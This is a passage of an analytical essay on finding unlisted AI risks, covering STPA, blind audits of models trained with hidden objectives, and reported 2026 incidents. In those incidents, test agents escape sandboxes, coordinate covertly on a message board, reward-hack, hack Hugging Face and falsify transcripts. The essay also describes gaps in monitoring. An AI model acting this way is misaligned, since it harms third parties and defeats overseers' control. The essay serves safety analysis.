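Mylius avoids the problem by applying STPA to the system around the model, which includes the staff, the monitoring software and the people who can shut the model down. The model is then one box in the diagram. This is sensible because many failures depend on whether somebody receives a warning and has the authority to act on it. But the analyst has to decide which arrows to draw from that box. The model may be able to influence its surroundings in a way that nobody has drawn, just as reading one row of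 memory could change the row next to it.

The other difference is that the system under review may look for routes itself. Unlike a coolant pipe, a language model may have been trained on a published list of pathways. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates models that can detect and manipulate tests. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

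Mylius argues for STPA partly because it breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks, many of which language models could do to save experts' time. A capable model might even find a route that no person would have thought of, as Lowe's program could. But a misaligned model could withhold the best route it found, whereas Lowe's program reported any attack its search found. Reviewers could reduce this risk by using several different models and having people check a sample of the work, though models with similar training may share blind spots.

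### Testing whether STPA adds anything

Mylius expects companies to object that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective, and that they lack people who know it. Mylius answers that analysts can save time and money by concentrating on the worst losses and reusing much of the work, and that expert judgement, though subjective, may be the best guide available when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Training is available, and someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

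A company might also say that its current process is good enough. Mylius replies that the coverage of an unsystematic process is hard to check. That is true, but a systematic process can't guarantee coverage of the real system either. The main advantage of a systematic process is that a reader can see which actions the analysts considered and which they skipped.

Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the company's existing list, and record the cost and any new scenarios. The pilot would be more informative if a second team spent the same number of hours brainstorming, because otherwise any new scenarios might come from the extra time rather than STPA. Judges who don't know which team wrote an entry could then decide whether it is plausible and whether it was already on the company's list.

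Even a successful pilot would mostly show that STPA can find more causes of a danger the company already had in mind. STPA starts from losses and hazards, and Mylius suggests threat modeling as a source of the hazards. The resulting scenarios may point to a new kind of risk, and Mylius expects that they sometimes will. To test this, the company would have to let the STPA team choose its own losses and hazards before seeing the existing list.

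## Alignment reviews: blind tests and the incidents of 2026

Comparing an STPA team's scenarios with a company's existing list cannot reveal a danger that both missed. A blind test can reveal at least one such danger, because one team trains a flaw into an AI model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems. Nobody had planted those failures, so they show what reviewers had overlooked in practice.

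### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit the biases, and the researchers then trained it to conceal this objective.

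Three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and could search the training data. They tried to provoke odd answers and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features people can label. They used these clues to choose what to search for in the training data, and found the invented documents there. All three identified the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to identify it.

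Only one team was in the restricted group, so the exercise can't show how much the extra access helped. The winners also had training data that described the flaw in words, which reviewers of a real model may lack. By 2025 researchers had long known about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, so the three teams found a new instance of a known class.

### Automated auditors

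People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents play it, using the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models. Each has one of 14 flaws and was trained not to confess it. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its flaw. It succeeds if another language model judges that any guess describes the flaw. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

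Auditors that could only talk to the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second language model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The same technique didn't help when auditors had to write the prompts themselves, partly because they never used it in two-thirds of the runs. The students at Leuven similarly left most of their catalogue unused.

Detection rates differed greatly from flaw to flaw.

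| Planted flaw | Conversation only | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with summaries from Petri |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with summaries from Petri |
| Argues against laws that regulate AI | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with varied prompts |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise | Rarely | 14 or 15 of 16, with varied prompts |

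The result of 15 out of 16 for the third flaw may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used that model while developing their tools. The auditors' success also depended on how the flaw was planted. Averaged over all the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their flaws from documents describing those flaws, as Anthropic's model had in 2025. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that has developed a flaw by accident.

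The Petri results come close to testing whether a checklist narrows the search, which no experiment has done directly. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Auditors that could read summaries of its 50 most notable conversations did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors without them. Half used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other auditors almost never raised.

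The attention hypothesis predicts this result, but the auditors were copies of one small language model and may not behave like human analysts. The summaries also produced a real gain on the second flaw in the table, a flaw that shows up best in the long conversations Petri conducts.

Most of the 14 flaws, such as flattery and invented citations, were familiar to researchers, so the benchmark mainly tests whether auditors can find new instances of known flaws. One of the stranger models becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors missed the flaw because they mistook it for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

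An auditor also gets no credit for finding a flaw that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the models already had quirks before the training, which makes it harder to say who has won. None of the 14 flaws involves several agents acting together.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes without permission to use the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release.

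The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had answers it would have accepted, but wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them. On either account this was reward hacking, which OpenAI had been studying for a decade.

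Three codes describe how a developer's earlier documents dealt with a danger: the developer listed it and guarded against it, listed it but assumed it away, or did not list it.

Escape from the sandbox belongs in the first group. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and to keep a model's network activity visible. OpenAI wrote this after the break-in, so it is weaker evidence than a list dated before the break-in would be. Reward hacking also belongs in the first group, since OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen.

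OpenAI largely assumed that a model under test would not harm outsiders. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, applies its risk assessment to models deployed outside the company, and only "in some cases" to models used inside it. OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It concentrated them on the work it "considered the highest-risk", which was employees' use of its most advanced models and some of the training. OpenAI says the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

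The company had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This is sensible if the sandbox holds, but everything else depended on that assumption, much as the banks' confidence in their cash machines depended on honest clerks.

### Coordination among agents

In most of OpenAI's tests, each agent is supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Together they did things that no single agent could have done.

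OpenAI's technical report attributes the break-in partly to "unexpected coordination among evaluation workloads". This danger counts as unlisted because the risks the report gives for the network controls do not include messages between agents. Yet OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and now believes this behavior carried over to agents without the tool.

The agents left their messages on an internal service that supplied all of them with software. An analyst using Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, could have given that service a row and would then have marked it as something one agent can change and another can read, which makes it a possible channel. The mechanism was therefore old, and for reviewers of AI systems it was a transferred class.

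This is easy to say after reading the reports. Before July, the analyst would have had to put a second agent in the diagram and treat a message between the two agents as harmful. All eight of Anthropic's pathways are framed around what "the model" might do, and a reviewer who frames the question that way has little reason to draw two copies of it.

People at OpenAI did see the messages. The technical report gives these dates.

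| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test whose agents are using the board; on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
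| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins |
| 19 July | A security alert leads to the investigation that uncovers the agents' role |

The first sighting came about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the problem in early July did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. The technical report says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A missing entry can therefore do harm even after somebody has noticed the danger, because nobody has decided who should be told or who may stop the test.

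Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI published two accounts of its own on the same day. In the shorter one, it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote "could have" instead of "should have".

Almost everything known about these earlier failures comes from OpenAI. Three outside investigators spent six days on its premises, but Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had asked them to look only at the days around the attack. METR confirms that the training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.

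### Three other incidents

OpenAI had an earlier warning from another model, designed to work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour getting around its sandbox's restrictions and also posted the results on a public website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations".

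Earlier models had given up when they met an obstacle, so their evaluations rarely showed what persistence could lead to. Many of the controls also checked one action at a time, although a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. STRIDE has the same weakness when analysts examine a diagram element by element. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

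Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the tests were misconfigured and went back to April. None of Anthropic's eight published pathways, which it had apparently used since February, describes a model attacking a third party's system because someone misconfigured a test. Anthropic's policy also does not require it to assess hacking. The staff who ran the tests may have had a more detailed, unpublished list.

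The third incident comes closest to a fair test of a hazard list, because the list preceded it. OpenAI warned in its technical report of 26 August that agents might find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise sound system. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models. The prediction was correct, though it wasn't difficult so soon after July. It also did not prevent the escape, just as Microsoft's knowledge of malicious cursor files did not prevent the animated cursor attack.

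| What happened | What the developer had on record | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left their sandboxes (OpenAI, July) | Controls on outbound traffic | Listed and guarded against |
| Agents cheated on their tasks (OpenAI, July) | Years of work on reward hacking | Listed and guarded against |
| A model under test harmed outsiders (OpenAI, July) | A framework mainly for released models; no monitors on these tests | Listed but assumed away |
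| Isolated agents coordinated (OpenAI, May to July) | An intention to keep them apart, but no stated control on messages | Not listed |
| A long-running model evaded controls step by step (OpenAI, before 20 July) | Controls on single actions | Not listed |
| Models attacked real organisations in misconfigured tests (Anthropic, April to July) | Eight pathways, mostly about sabotage | Not listed |
| A model used a configuration error (OpenAI, September) | The warning of 26 August | Listed and guarded against |

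Other readers could defend different codes. For example, they might say that OpenAI listed coordination, since it meant to keep the agents apart, and then assumed that they would stay apart. The table also can't give a rate, because OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and most of those cases are not public.

### What OpenAI added

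After the break-in, OpenAI changed how it tests and trains its models. Some of the changes would help only against a similar incident, while others could also stop a danger nobody has listed.

| Addition | What it answers | Use against an unlisted danger |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during training | The escape | Helps if the danger requires the internet |
| Monitors on all training and tests in which the most capable models use tools | The tests that had no monitors | Helps if the reasoning or actions reveal the danger and the monitor recognises it |
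| Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible | The message board and the impossible tasks | Little |
| Rules on which behaviour staff must report and who can stop a test | The warnings nobody acted on | Helps if the behaviour resembles one that the rules name |
| Audits meant to find new kinds of misalignment | No particular incident | This is their purpose, but OpenAI has not explained the method |

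OpenAI accepts that "Future incidents may not resemble this one" and prioritises general techniques. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, written after the account of the long-running model, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a company that repairs one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb". His criticism applies more to the new training, which teaches models to avoid the mistakes of July, than to cutting off the internet, which works whatever leads a model to try to get out.

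The monitors lie somewhere in between. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it also says it used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the same incident that informed them, which is the problem Mowshowitz raised about Anthropic's eight pathways.

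A monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agents did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined had small parts that agents had falsified. OpenAI responds in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

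On 28 September OpenAI made a broader proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI would apply them before a model is ready for deployment, which makes sense because the agents had begun leaving each other messages during training.

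The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case is in one respect a general remedy, because its writers must argue that the whole system is safe and readers can question their assumptions. A safety case for the July tests would have had to state that the sandbox would hold and that the agents could not communicate, and a critic could have asked for evidence of both. But the writers could have left out the second claim because they had never thought of it, and a well-organised argument would not have revealed the gap. The third part of the guidelines, on investigations, would add the danger to the next safety case only after an incident.

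OpenAI has also begun to search for weaknesses proactively, by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its rebuilt research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in software, escaped from sandboxes and "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries". OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was running such exercises continuously, and the attacking teams had to try, among other things, to establish contact between isolated agents.

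This adds coordination to the list and produces entries that no person had to think of. Like Lowe's search, though, it covers only the goals that people set. An agent told to reach the internet will not report a danger unrelated to it. OpenAI uses its strongest models for the work, so it also has to trust them to report every route they find.

The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, described several further weaknesses on 22 October, after a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Nobody had planted these faults, and they were in the safeguard OpenAI was relying on to catch what its lists left out.

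OpenAI says it now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before release. If it published the safety cases with their dates, outsiders could count the later incidents that do not appear in any of them.
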